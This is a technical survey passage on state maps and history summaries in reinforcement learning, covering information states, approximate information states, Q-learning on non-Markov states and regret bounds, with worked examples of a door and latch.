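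An action that is best in the state $\phi(h)$ is therefore best after the history $h$, and planning or learning takes time polynomial in the number of states in the small MDP. Theorems about finite MDPs also apply if the small MDP meets their other conditions. A state map cannot help if the environment itself violates one of those conditions. For example, if a press could jam the door permanently, the small MDP would need a "jammed" state with no way out, and the bound for UCRL2 would still be infinite.

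### Information states

Subramanian and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition. A summary $z = \phi(h)$ is an information state if it meets two conditions for every history and action:

$$\mathbb{E}[r' \mid h, a] = \mathbb{E}[r' \mid \phi(h), a]$$

$$\Pr(z' \mid h, a) = \Pr(z' \mid \phi(h), a)$$

The first condition involves only the expected reward, so an agent may merge a history after which pressing always gives a reward of 0.5 with one after which it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Hutter's condition keeps these two histories separate, though he says this would be easy to change.

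The second condition requires that the summary be enough to predict its own next value, which can be much easier than predicting the next observation. Suppose a screen beside the door counts through the digits from 0 to 9. The agent's previous action does not help predict the next digit, but that action is still an information state, because the digits affect neither the reward nor the summary's next value.

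Subramanian and colleagues prove that every information state has a Bellman equation whose solution gives a policy that does as well as any policy using the whole history. The full history and the belief state of a POMDP are always information states, and a window of the last few steps sometimes is one.

All three qualify in the earlier example of the sticking latch. If a press opens the door, the latch was released and still is. If the door stays shut after a press, the latch must have been locked before that press, so nothing earlier matters. A wait always locks it. After the first step, the agent can therefore have only four different beliefs, and the last step alone determines which:

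| Last step | Belief that the latch is released | Value of pressing now ($\gamma = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | 8.78 |
| press, door shut, light off | 1/3 | 9.19 |
| press, door shut, light on | 0.947 | 9.94 |
| press, door opened | 1 | 10 |

Sinha and Mahajan give the fixed window as a simple example of a summary that may fail these conditions. Suppose a different door opens on every second press, however long the agent waits in between. If the agent waits longer than its window covers, it cannot tell whether the next press will open the door. One remembered bit that flips with each press is enough to tell it.

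Since the full history is an information state in every environment, a useful summary has to be small as well as Markov. At the original door, the last ten actions are just as Markov as the last one. But they give 1,024 states instead of 2 and a diameter of 10 instead of 1, so UCRL2's regret bound would become informative only after about 8 trillion steps, instead of 137,000.

A good summary may also require less knowledge than a belief state. Subramanian and colleagues discuss a machine whose wear is hidden until someone stops it for inspection. The machine's condition after its last inspection or repair, together with the time since then, is an information state. The agent can keep track of both without knowing how quickly the machine wears out.

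### How much a state map can merge

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise results on five kinds of state map that they had proved in 2006. Each kind preserves less than the one before, and so allows more merging:

| What merged states must share | Planning in the merged MDP | Q-learning on merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between merged states | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
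| Action values under every policy | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values ($Q^*$) | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | optimal | may not converge unless the agent's behaviour is fixed, but its preferred actions are optimal either way |
| The best action only | can be suboptimal | can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The first row is the Markov state map, whose definition varies somewhat between papers. Walsh and colleagues give bisimulation as an example, while *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* treats bisimulation as a weaker condition that allows coarser maps.

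A map that preserves only $Q^*$ may merge states with different futures. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 0.9 now and a reward of 1 on the next step have the same value, so the map need not distinguish them. These results are for finite MDPs, but Hutter and Majeed have developed a separate theory of $Q^*$-preserving maps on histories.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower rows with a small grid world. Besides its position, the agent has a colour and a counter, each with $d$ possible values. It can raise either one, but doing so only loses reward. Raising the colour reduces the reward more when the colour is already high, so a map that preserves $Q^*$ has to record the colour but can drop the counter. A map that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both. With $d = 100$, each position has 10,000 combinations of colour and counter, which the first map reduces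 to 100 and the second to 1.

The guarantee fails in the last row of the table, and a change to the door shows how. Suppose the agent also receives 0.6 whenever it waits. Pressing is still best after either action (10 against 8.7 after a press, 9 against 8.7 after a wait), so a map that preserves only the best action may merge all histories into a single state. If the agent estimates rewards from a period of random behaviour, half of its presses follow another press, so the estimated reward is 0.5 for pressing and 0.6 for waiting. With only one state, the choice of action doesn't affect later rewards, so planning leads to waiting forever, for a return of 6. Q-learning on the same data makes the same mistake, settling at 6 for waiting and 5.9 for pressing.

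The merged state is good enough for acting, since "always press" needs no memory. But estimating the value of a single action fails, because the estimate averages over histories with different prospects. An agent that tried whole policies and compared their returns would find that pressing is better, and Walsh and colleagues remark that such policy search may still be effective with these maps.

### Approximate information states

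Exact summaries are rare outside designed examples. Subramanian and colleagues therefore allow errors in both conditions. An approximate information state $z$ comes with a predicted reward $\hat r(z,a)$ and predicted probabilities $\hat p(z' \mid z,a)$ for its next value $z'$. For every history and action, the predicted reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected reward, and the predicted distribution of $z'$ must be within $\delta$ of the true one.

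These predictions define an MDP on the summaries. If $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ are its optimal action values and state values, then

$$\left|\,Q^*(h,a) - \hat Q(\phi(h),a)\,\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma K \delta}{1-\gamma}$$

and the policy that is optimal in this MDP loses at most twice as much in the real environment:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2(\varepsilon + \gamma K \delta)}{1-\gamma}$$

The constant $K$ converts an error in probabilities into an error in value. Each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon + \gamma K\delta$, and the discounted sum over all steps gives the denominator. The loss is doubled because the agent may both overrate the action it chooses and underrate the best one.

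$K$ depends on how one measures the distance between two distributions. If $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, $K$ is half the gap between the highest and lowest values of $\hat V$. This gap is at most $\text{span}(\hat r)/(1-\gamma)$, where the span is the largest predicted reward minus the smallest, so

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta\,\text{span}(\hat r)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

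Many authors define total variation distance as half that sum. With their $\delta$, the second term has to be doubled.

If an agent at the sticking latch ignores the light, its summary has three values: it waited, it pressed and the door stayed shut, or it pressed and the door opened. Only the second is inexact, since it merges the beliefs 1/3 and 0.947. The best compromise is to predict that the next press will open the door with probability 0.640, halfway between them. The reward error is then 0.307. The distribution error is twice that, 0.614, because it also counts the equal error in the probability that the door stays shut. The second row below replaces the light with a nearly useless one, which comes on with probability 0.51 if the latch is released and 0.50 if it is locked.

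| Light that the agent ignores | $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Loss bound from the span of rewards | Loss bound with the actual $K$ | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative (0.9 / 0.2) | 0.307 | 0.614 | 61.4 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Nearly useless (0.51 / 0.50) | 0.0032 | 0.0064 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0 |

No agent can lose more than 10 here, so both bounds in the first row are vacuous. Yet the agent loses nothing by ignoring the light, because pressing is best whatever the light shows. The bounds don't reflect this because they limit prediction errors, and not all such errors change what the agent does.

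They also require $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to hold for every history, however rare. In this example the bound from the span of rewards is $200\varepsilon$, so it is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the same formula gives $20{,}000\varepsilon$ and the largest possible return is 100, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.005. A summary that is accurate enough to give a useful guarantee at one discount factor may therefore give none at a higher one.

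Better constants can rescue a guarantee. Suppose an agent computes its exact belief over two hidden states but rounds it to the nearest hundredth before choosing an action. The rounded belief differs from the exact one by at most 0.01 in total. An earlier bound by François-Lavet and colleagues limits the loss to $2 \times 0.01/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 20 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards up to 1. The bound that Subramanian and colleagues derive for the same case is

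$$\frac{2 \times 0.01}{1-\gamma} + \frac{6\gamma \times 0.01}{(1-\gamma)^2} = 0.2 + 5.4 = 5.6$$

The first figure is vacuous and the second is not, although the agent is the same.

### Worst cases instead of averages

Some applications need a guarantee for every run, or lack reliable probabilities. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) replaces probability distributions with sets of possible outcomes, and the expected reward with the highest cost that could occur at any step. It again starts with the whole history as the state. Instead of a belief, the agent can keep the set of hidden states consistent with its history.

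Summaries can be approximate here too. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) compares the set of cost and next-summary pairs that are possible given the full memory with the set that is possible given only the summary. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets, which is the farthest that any point in either set is from the nearest point in the other, must be at most $\varepsilon$. For example, the sets $\{0, 1\}$ and $\{0, 0.9\}$ are 0.1 apart. Dave and colleagues prove that planning with such a summary has a bounded worst-case loss.

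A worst-case guarantee can also become vacuous. If all we know about the latch is that it may stick on any press, it might stick every time. In the worst case, the door then never opens under any policy, so always pressing scores no higher than always waiting under the worst-case criterion. The guarantee has content only if we assume some limit on how often the latch can stick.

### Memory in an environment that is already Markov

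A summary of the past can also help an agent that sees the full state but cannot use all of it. In *On learning history-based policies for controlling Markov decision processes*, Patil, Mahajan and Precup (2024) give an example with four visible states, one of which carries a very large penalty. The agent must choose each action using only a feature with two possible values. If the feature depends only on the current state, no policy based on its current value can keep the agent out of the penalty state. But if the feature also depends on the previous state and action, a policy based on it can match the optimal policy exactly, provided the starting state is known.

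The example works because each action in each state has only two possible outcomes, so one bit is enough to report which occurred. The controller has its own memory and can work out the current state from the sequence of bits. That memory needs four values, so the example reduces how much information the controller receives at each step, but not how much the agent has to remember overall.

Patil and colleagues also prove a loss bound of the form $2(\varepsilon + \gamma\kappa\delta)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\kappa$ corresponds to $K$. The bound covers policies that act on the current feature alone, so applying it to their example means counting the controller's memory as part of the feature. $\delta$ is the error in predicting the next full state, and keeping it small is a stricter requirement than predicting the next summary well.

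### Which environments have small exact summaries

The simplest case is a $k$-order process, in which only the last $k$ steps affect what comes next, so a window of those steps is an exact summary. Hutter describes classical physics as approximately second-order ($k = 2$). The number of states is finite but grows exponentially with $k$.

Regular decision processes, which Brafman and De Giacomo introduced in 2019, are a broader class. Following the definition in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), such a process has a finite set of internal states $q$, a known type of update and a rule for what the agent observes:

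$$q_{t+1} = \delta(q_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim e(q_t, a_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is a function, unrelated to the error above, and $e$ gives the probabilities of the next observation, which includes the reward. The agent does not see $q$, but the only randomness in the update comes from the observation, so an agent that knew $\delta$ and the initial state could compute $q$ from its history. The map from histories to $q$ is therefore a Markov state map with finitely many states.

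The door that opens on every second press is a regular decision process with two internal states, but not a $k$-order process for any $k$. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) uses the T-maze, a standard memory test in which the agent receives a signal at the start of a corridor and needs it at the junction at the far end. The T-maze is also regular but not $k$-order. The sticking latch is also a regular decision process, with the beliefs in the table as its internal states.

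Regular decision processes have the same expressive power as finite MDPs (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, 2023), because adding $q$ to the state produces a finite MDP. The class is useful because it describes environments whose states nobody has identified yet and limits how complicated those states can be. Without such a limit, what happens next can depend on an infinitely long history, which prevents efficient learning (*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, 2024).

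Many simple environments fall outside this class. Take two slot machines that either pay or don't, with fixed odds drawn at random before the agent starts. The order of past results doesn't matter, so the number of wins and losses on each machine is an exact summary. After 20 pulls there are 1,771 possible sets of counts, compared with about 1.1 trillion histories, so planning over a limited number of steps takes far less computation. But the total count rises with every pull, so no state recurs, and the convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning in one unbroken run is as vacuous as it was for histories.

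In the most extreme case, an environment assigns every history its own rewards, 0 or 1 for each of two actions, by tossing a coin for each entry in an endless table. The table has no pattern, so no two histories have the same future, and the smallest exact summary is the history itself. Approximation does not help either. Merging two histories whose next rewards are 0 and 1 makes $\varepsilon$ at least 0.5, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the term $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is at least 10, the largest possible return. Sorting histories into four groups by their next rewards brings $\varepsilon$ down to 0, but knowing the current group does not help predict the next one. The best possible $\delta$ is therefore 1.5, and the loss bound from the span of rewards is 135.

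## State maps that are not Markov but still support good decisions

If an environment has a separate coin toss for every history, no small summary of the history can predict what comes next. But an agent may not need such predictions to act well. It needs to know how good each action is, which can be the same after two histories with very different futures.

### Grouping histories by value

Hutter studies state maps that merge two histories only if their optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$:

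$$\left|\,Q^*(h,a) - Q^*(\tilde h,a)\,\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } a, \text{ whenever } \phi(h) = \phi(\tilde h)$$

The resulting states need not be Markov. In one of his examples, the agent's actions have no effect, and the map sorts four possible observations into two groups. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the groups have values of 4.74 and 5.26. One observation in the lower-valued group gives a reward of 0.24 and leads to either group with equal probability. The other gives no reward and always leads to the higher-valued group. Both have a value of 4.74, so the map may merge them, even though the probability of staying in the lower-valued group is 1/2 after the first and 0 after the second.

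Planning requires an MDP, and Hutter builds one by averaging. Take any weights $B(h \mid s,a)$ that are positive only for histories in group $s$ and add up to 1, and define

$$p(s', r' \mid s, a) = \sum_{h} B(h \mid s,a)\, P_\phi(s' r' \mid h a)$$

where $P_\phi$ is, as before, the probability that history $h$ and action $a$ lead to state $s'$ and reward $r'$. This surrogate MDP is Markov by construction, but it generally misdescribes how the states follow one another.

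Its optimal policy is good anyway. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the surrogate's optimal action values $q^*$ and the true $Q^*$. If we average the Bellman equations of all the histories in a group, we get the surrogate's equation, except for errors in the future values, which contribute at most $\gamma\delta$. The average of $Q^*$ over a group is also within $\varepsilon$ of each member's own value. So $\delta \le \gamma\delta + \varepsilon$, which gives

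$$\delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{loss} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The second inequality limits how much an agent loses by following the surrogate's optimal policy in the real environment. If $\varepsilon = 0$, it loses nothing, whatever the weights. This is important because a learning agent's own behaviour determines the weights.

### A limit on the number of states

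Hutter then lets the values themselves define the map. Divide the range of possible values, from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, into steps of width $\varepsilon$, and merge two histories if each action's value falls into the same step for both. The number of groups depends only on the grid. To keep the loss below a chosen $\varepsilon'$, it is enough to have

$$|S| \le \left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}$$

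states, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This holds for every environment, however long its memory. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two actions and a permitted loss of 1 out of 10, the bound is $3{,}000^2$, or 9 million states.

The exponent makes the bound enormous when there are many actions. Majeed and Hutter (2021), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, reduce it by writing each action as a string of binary digits, which the agent chooses one at a time. Until the string is complete, the agent receives a dummy observation and a reward of 0. It now chooses between only two options at each step, so the exponent falls to 2. But each original step has become $d$ steps, where $d$ is the number of digits, so the discount factor per digit has to rise to $\gamma^{1/d}$. The new bound is

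$$|S| \le \frac{4\,(1-\gamma+d)^6}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon'^2 (1-\gamma)^6}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon' = 1$, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Actions | Original bound | With binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 million | 8.7 million |
| 10 | about $6 \times 10^{34}$ | 23 billion |
| 1,024 | about $4 \times 10^{3560}$ | 5.2 trillion |

Majeed and Hutter caution that the bound remains huge for any reasonable accuracy and discount factor.

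### Whether the universal bound has content

The map sorts histories by $Q^*$, which the agent is trying to find. Hutter himself raises the objection that anyone who knew $Q^*$ could read off the best action and would not need the surrogate MDP.

The bound covers only the number of states, not the work of finding which state a history belongs to. In the environment with a coin toss for every history, 9 million states are enough, but the agent must consult an infinite table of tosses to find a history's state. Such a map may not save memory either, because the current state and the latest observation may not determine the next state, so the agent may have to store the whole history.

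For any environment with two actions, grouping histories by their best action gives a map with two states, which is enough to store an optimal policy. But planning on such a map can go wrong, as it did in the previous section's door example when waiting also gave a reward of 0.6. The extra states in Hutter's construction ensure that planning in the surrogate MDP finds a good policy for any weights.

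The bound therefore guarantees very little for an agent that starts without a map, but the theorem behind it is more useful to an agent with a list of candidate maps. Hutter argues that if one of these maps nearly preserves $Q^*$, its states need not also be Markov, and the agent can estimate the surrogate by counting what follows each state and action. These estimates converge to the right averages under fairly weak conditions. However, Hutter warns that regret bounds such as UCRL2's do not carry over automatically. Their proofs assume that successive outcomes of the same action in the same state are independent, which may be false if the states are not Markov.

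### What Q-learning converges to

An agent can also run Q-learning directly on the groups, with one table entry for each state and action. Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, prove that the estimates converge even if the states are not Markov. They assume that the agent explores according to a fixed policy, that its experience has stable long-run statistics, that every state-action pair keeps occurring, and that the step sizes shrink in the usual way. The limit is the solution of

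$$Q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar p$ are the average reward and the frequencies of next states when the exploring agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. These averages define a surrogate MDP of Hutter's kind, with weights that reflect the agent's exploration. Sinha and Mahajan give the corresponding theorem for POMDPs, where the state may be any summary that the agent updates step by step.

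Majeed and Hutter showed in 2018 that Q-learning on a state map converges to the optimal values $Q^*$ exactly when $Q^*$ is the same for all histories in each group. That this condition is sufficient also follows from Hutter's theorem with $\varepsilon = 0$, which gives $Q^*$ as the limit whatever the exploration policy. The condition is necessary because histories in the same group share a table entry, which cannot equal two different numbers.

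When $Q^*$ does differ within a group, the limit depends on how the agent explores. Take the door that also pays 0.6 for waiting, and an agent with a single state that presses with probability $p$ at every step while it explores. Pressing then pays $p$ on average, since that is how often the previous action was also a press. The previous section covered $p = 0.5$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning converges to these values:

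| Probability of pressing while exploring | Estimate for pressing | Estimate for waiting | Preferred action | Its long-run reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 | wait | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 | wait | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 6.9 | press | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 8.7 | press | 1 |

All four agents have the same environment, the same state and unlimited data, but two learn the wrong action. This cannot happen in a finite MDP if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

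Chandak and colleagues also limit the error. Suppose that the probabilities of the next observation given the agent's state are always within $\varepsilon$ of those given the full history, in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). With rewards between 0 and 1, the learned values are then within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the optimal values based on the full history. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is $100\varepsilon$, so the bound is vacuous unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1. It also penalises a state for failing to predict irrelevant observations, such as the digits on the screen beside the door. A bound for approximate information states, which Sinha and Mahajan apply to the same limit, avoids this second problem. Both bounds are about the limit. Chandak and colleagues expect the missing Markov property to cause further errors in any finite run, although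 these average out in the end.

### A chain on which learning fails

Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that the learning algorithm R-Max can fail even with a nearly perfect state map. R-Max treats every action as if it led to the highest possible reward until it has tried that action $m$ times. In an ordinary finite MDP, R-Max makes only a polynomial number of mistakes with high probability.

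Abel's environment is a row of three states, and the agent starts at the left end. It can move left, move right or stay (which Abel calls "loop"). Staying gives a reward of 0.001 in the first two states and a final reward of 1 in the third, while moving gives none. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the optimal values of moving right are about 0.90 in the first state and 0.95 in the second, and the values of the other two actions differ by even less between these states. A map that allows differences of 0.1 can therefore merge the first two states. The agent can still follow the optimal policy of moving right until the third state and then staying.

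R-Max has to break ties between untried actions, and Abel assumes that it repeats the order left, right, stay. The first move left has no effect, the move right leads to the second state, and the agent stays there for one step. The next move left takes it back to the start. It never moves right twice in a row, so it never reaches the third state. After $m$ rounds, its data show that no action leads out of the merged state and that staying gives the highest reward. It then stays forever, receiving a reward of 0.001 per step. A larger $m$ only delays this, so the number of mistakes has no limit.

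This happens because R-Max tried moving right only from the first state, so its surrogate MDP gives the second state no weight for that action. A planner that gave both states equal weight would calculate that moving right reaches the third state half the time, and would value that action at 0.905, far above the value of staying. Abel notes more generally that learning through a map differs from learning in a fixed merged MDP, because the mix of underlying states changes whenever the agent's policy does.

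Hutter's theorem holds for any weights, including these, but its bound on the loss is vacuous here. The largest difference within the merged state is 0.0475, so the loss is at most $2 \times 0.0475 / 0.05^2 = 38$, and no policy can earn more than 1. His bound on the error in the values, $0.0475/0.05 = 0.95$, is nearly exact. R-Max estimates the value of moving right as about 0.02, while the true value in the second state is 0.95, so the error is about 0.93.

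An exact map would have prevented the failure. For the first two states to have the same $Q^*$, the step from the first to the second would need a reward of 0.0475. R-Max would then receive a much larger reward for moving right than for staying, so it would keep moving right until it reached the third state. The reward missing from the original chain is small for one step, but R-Max's surrogate MDP moves from the merged state back to itself, so it counts the missing reward again at every future step, and the total is the whole value of the goal.

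The failure also depends on the order in which R-Max tries actions, and an agent that explored at random would soon move right twice in a row. Abel leaves open whether a similar result holds for Delayed Q-learning, another algorithm with a limit on its mistakes. In some of his other experiments, merging states that differed only in irrelevant ways helped both Q-learning and Delayed Q-learning. One of these experiments used a grid of four rooms where the agent could repaint the floor without affecting anything else. But when he merged all the squares in each room of a similar grid into one state, Delayed Q-learning did far worse. A map that keeps good policies available can therefore speed up learning, but the learner must also collect data that lets it recognise those policies.

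### A regret bound that counts the agent's states

Dong and colleagues prove a guarantee for an agent that does its own exploration. The agent runs Q-learning on a state that it updates from its last state, action and observation. It adds a bonus to its estimates for actions it has seldom tried, and lengthens its planning horizon as it gathers data. A horizon of $\tau$ steps corresponds to the discount factor $\gamma = 1 - 1/\tau$.

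They measure how much the agent's state leaves out by its distortion. For a given horizon $\tau$, this is the largest difference in optimal action value between two histories with the same agent state:

$$\Delta_\tau = \max_{s,a} \left( \sup_{h:\,\phi(h)=s} Q^*_\gamma(h,a) - \inf_{h:\,\phi(h)=s} Q^*_\gamma(h,a) \right)$$

Their bound uses $\bar\Delta_\tau$, the largest distortion over all horizons of $\tau$ or more. It also depends on the reward averaging time from the earlier section on learning, which is roughly how long one must watch a policy to judge its long-run average. If $\tau$ is the averaging time of the best policy that uses only the agent's state, then the regret compared with the best possible average reward is at most

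$$\left(120\sqrt{SA\log(2T^2)} + 5\tau\right) T^{4/5} + 4\bar\Delta_\tau T + \left(54SA + 18\log T\right) T^{1/5} + 2\tau^5$$

where $S$ is the number of agent states and $A$ the number of actions. The number of states in the environment doesn't appear at all.

Every term except $4\bar\Delta_\tau T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so in the long run the agent's average regret is at most four times the distortion. This is close to the best possible bound, because in some environments even the best policy based on the agent's state falls short of the optimum by the full distortion. Some standard planning methods that merge states can fall short by nearly the distortion multiplied by the averaging time, which may be far worse.

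The exponent $4/5$ comes from balancing two errors. For an agent with a fixed horizon $\tau$, Dong and colleagues show that learning errors contribute regret of order $\tau^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, while planning only $\tau$ steps ahead contributes regret of order $T/\tau$. Setting $\tau = T^{1/5}$ makes both of order $T^{4/5}$. The average regret then falls only as $T^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as much experience. They suspect that a better algorithm could achieve an exponent of $2/3$, which would reduce that factor to 8.

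The original door, which pays only for two presses in a row, shows what happens when the agent's state contains too little or too much:

| Agent's state | States | Distortion | Limit on average regret | Steps until the bound beats $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1 | 1 | 4 | never |
| Previous action | 2 | 0 | 0 | about $4 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Full history | infinite | 0 | none | never |

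With a single state, the value of pressing after a press differs by 1 from its value after a wait, at every horizon. The resulting bound of 4 is vacuous because no agent can lose more than 1 per step. "Always press" is optimal and needs only one state, so the bound overstates the loss, for the same reason that the bounds for approximate information states do.

When the state is the full history, the distortion disappears, but there are so many states that the bound is vacuous, as it was for UCRL2. Even if $S$ counts only the $T$ histories the agent visits, the first term grows at least as fast as $T^{1.3}$.

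Between these extremes the guarantee has content, but only after a very long time. UCRL2's bound for the same two states becomes informative after about 137,000 steps, though it requires those states to be Markov. Even with no distortion and an averaging time of 1, Dong and colleagues' bound is informative after $10^{20}$ steps only if the agent's table has no more than about 74 entries. They say that regret bounds of this kind tend to be very weak and are mainly useful for qualitative insight.

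Their simulation better shows what such an agent can do. An agent runs a service station where each customer pays 1 dollar. Fast service takes one step but costs 50 cents, and slow service is free but may take longer. The chance of a new customer depends on the longest service time among the last twelve customers, but the agent's state records only whether a customer is present. Always serving fast is optimal and earns 50 cents per step. Two simpler agents start with slow service and would switch only if their estimates favoured fast service, which never happens. The Q-learning agent learned that faster service brings more customers, and its earnings rose. It used smoother, tuned schedules for its horizon and bonuses, however, and the version in the theorem took much longer to improve.

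### Policies that change with time

Q-learning on an agent state produces a fixed rule that gives one preferred action for each agent state. If the agent state is an information state, a rule of this kind can be optimal. Otherwise, a rule that changes over time may do much better, because the agent can infer something about the hidden state from the time.

Sinha and Mahajan illustrate this with an endless row of numbered cells, each in one of two colours. The agent starts in cell 1 and sees only the colour of its current cell. Action 0 is correct in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time, and action 1 is correct in all other cells. A correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while a wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent can get a reward of 1 at every step by following a fixed list of actions and ignoring the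 colours, which gives a return of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The best deterministic rule based on the current colour has a return of 4.02, because it repeatedly gets two rewards, makes a mistake and starts again. In simulations, randomising the rule made almost no difference.

Sinha and Mahajan also prove that randomising is never necessary if the rule may change with time. A designer can find the best time-varying rule by planning over the joint probabilities of the hidden state and the agent's state, but this requires a model of the environment.

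If a learning agent added the step number to its state, no state would recur, and the convergence guarantee would again be vacuous. A clock that starts over after a fixed number of steps avoids this, and Sinha and Mahajan report that the convergence theorem for Q-learning extends to such periodic rules. In the row of cells, a clock with a period of 44 steps is enough to come within 0.2 of the optimal return, because rewards after the first 44 steps add so little to it.

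Whether Q-learning finds the periodic rule can depend on how the agent explores. In the earlier example, a door opens whenever the present action differs from the previous one. An agent that tracks only whether the step number is odd or even can alternate between pressing and waiting and earn 1 at every step. If it explores by tossing a fair coin, the previous action differs from the present one half the time, whichever action it takes now, so both actions earn 0.5 on average and Q-learning assigns them equal values. If it instead presses with probability 0.6 on even steps and 0.4 on odd ones, pressing earns an average of 0.6 on even steps and waiting earns an average of 0.6 on odd ones, so Q-learning converges to values that favour alternating.

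## Learning the summary from experience

The guarantees in the last two sections assume that the agent is given a state map. If the agent has to find the map itself, much of the original difficulty returns, and a full guarantee must also cover that search.

### Scoring a map by code length

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to score any state map on the agent's own history. Applying the map to each past step gives a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The score is the number of bits needed to write down the states and rewards as if an MDP had produced them:

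$$\text{Cost}(\phi \mid h) = CL(\text{states} \mid \text{actions}) + CL(\text{rewards} \mid \text{states, actions}) + CL(\phi)$$

$CL$ stands for code length. The last term is the length of a description of the map itself, which one can drop if all the candidates are simple. For $n$ outcomes of $m$ possible kinds, where kind $i$ makes up a share $\hat\theta_i$ of the total, the code length is about

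$$CL = n \sum_{i} \hat\theta_i \log_2 \frac{1}{\hat\theta_i} + \frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$$

The first part is the code length of the outcomes, which is 0 if they are all the same. The second is the code length of the shares, recorded to the precision that $n$ samples allow. Hutter applies this formula separately to the next states after each state-action pair and to the rewards after each kind of transition.

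Suppose an agent has taken 1,000 random actions at the door, and the candidate states are the last $k$ actions:

| State | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same ($k=0$) | 0 | 509.0 | 509.0 |
| Last action | 15.9 | 15.9 | 31.9 |
| Last two actions | 83.6 | 27.9 | 111.5 |
| Last three actions | 334.1 | 47.7 | 381.8 |

With a single state, the rewards for pressing look like coin tosses and take many bits to record. Remembering one action makes them predictable. Remembering more actions doesn't improve the predictions, but it adds states whose transition frequencies also have to be recorded.

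Hutter notes that when the map keeps the whole history, no state repeats and the coding breaks down. The formula omits constant terms, which are all that remain with one sample per state. Without them, this map would get a perfect score of 0, because each state-action pair has a single outcome and $\log_2 1 = 0$. Hutter also gives a version for sparse data that adds one bit for each possible next state. Over the 1,000 steps, it adds about a million bits for the full-history map and 16 bits for the map that keeps only the last action.

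Hutter suggests looking for a low-scoring map with a random search that starts from a single state and repeatedly splits a state or merges several. The search accepts every change that lowers the score, and accepts a change that raises it with a probability that halves for each bit added to the score.

This search can get stuck even in Hutter's small example. The observations are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and each reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one. Lower scores are better. A map that remembers two flips scores $n + 12\log_2(n/4)$, which beats the single-state map's $2n + 1.5\log_2 n$ from about 25 steps on. But to reach it, the search has to pass through the map that remembers one flip, which scores $2n + 4\log_2(n/2)$, worse than remembering nothing. With 1,000 steps of data, the search would accept that first split about once in two million attempts. With 25 steps, it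 would accept it about once in 200, so it helps to start searching early. Hutter lists two major open problems, among others: finding better search algorithms, and deciding whether a refined score that codes only the rewards is the right criterion. The method therefore has no guarantee about how much reward the agent will earn.

### Choosing from a list of maps

Guarantees exist for an easier problem, where the agent has a finite list of state maps and at least one of them is Markov, but the agent doesn't know which. It learns in one unbroken run, and its regret is measured against the best policy for the best Markov map on the list.

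Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2013), in *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bound for this problem. Their algorithm, BLB, works in stages that double in length. In a stage of $\tau$ steps, it uses the first $\tau^{2/3}$ steps to try the maps in turn. It runs UCRL2 on each as if that map were Markov and records the average reward. For the rest of the stage it uses the map with the highest average after subtracting a margin for error, and it switches to another if the rewards fall below that level.

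The regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. The trials add at most $\tau^{2/3}$ to the regret and give estimates of average rewards that are accurate to within roughly $1/\sqrt{\tau^{2/3}} = \tau^{-1/3}$. An error of that size over $\tau$ steps adds another $\tau^{2/3}$. However, BLB requires a guess of the diameter $D$ of the Markov map's MDP, and one natural way of guessing adds a constant of up to $2^D$ to the bound. For a diameter of 30, this constant can reach about a billion, which would make the bound uninformative for at least the first billion steps.

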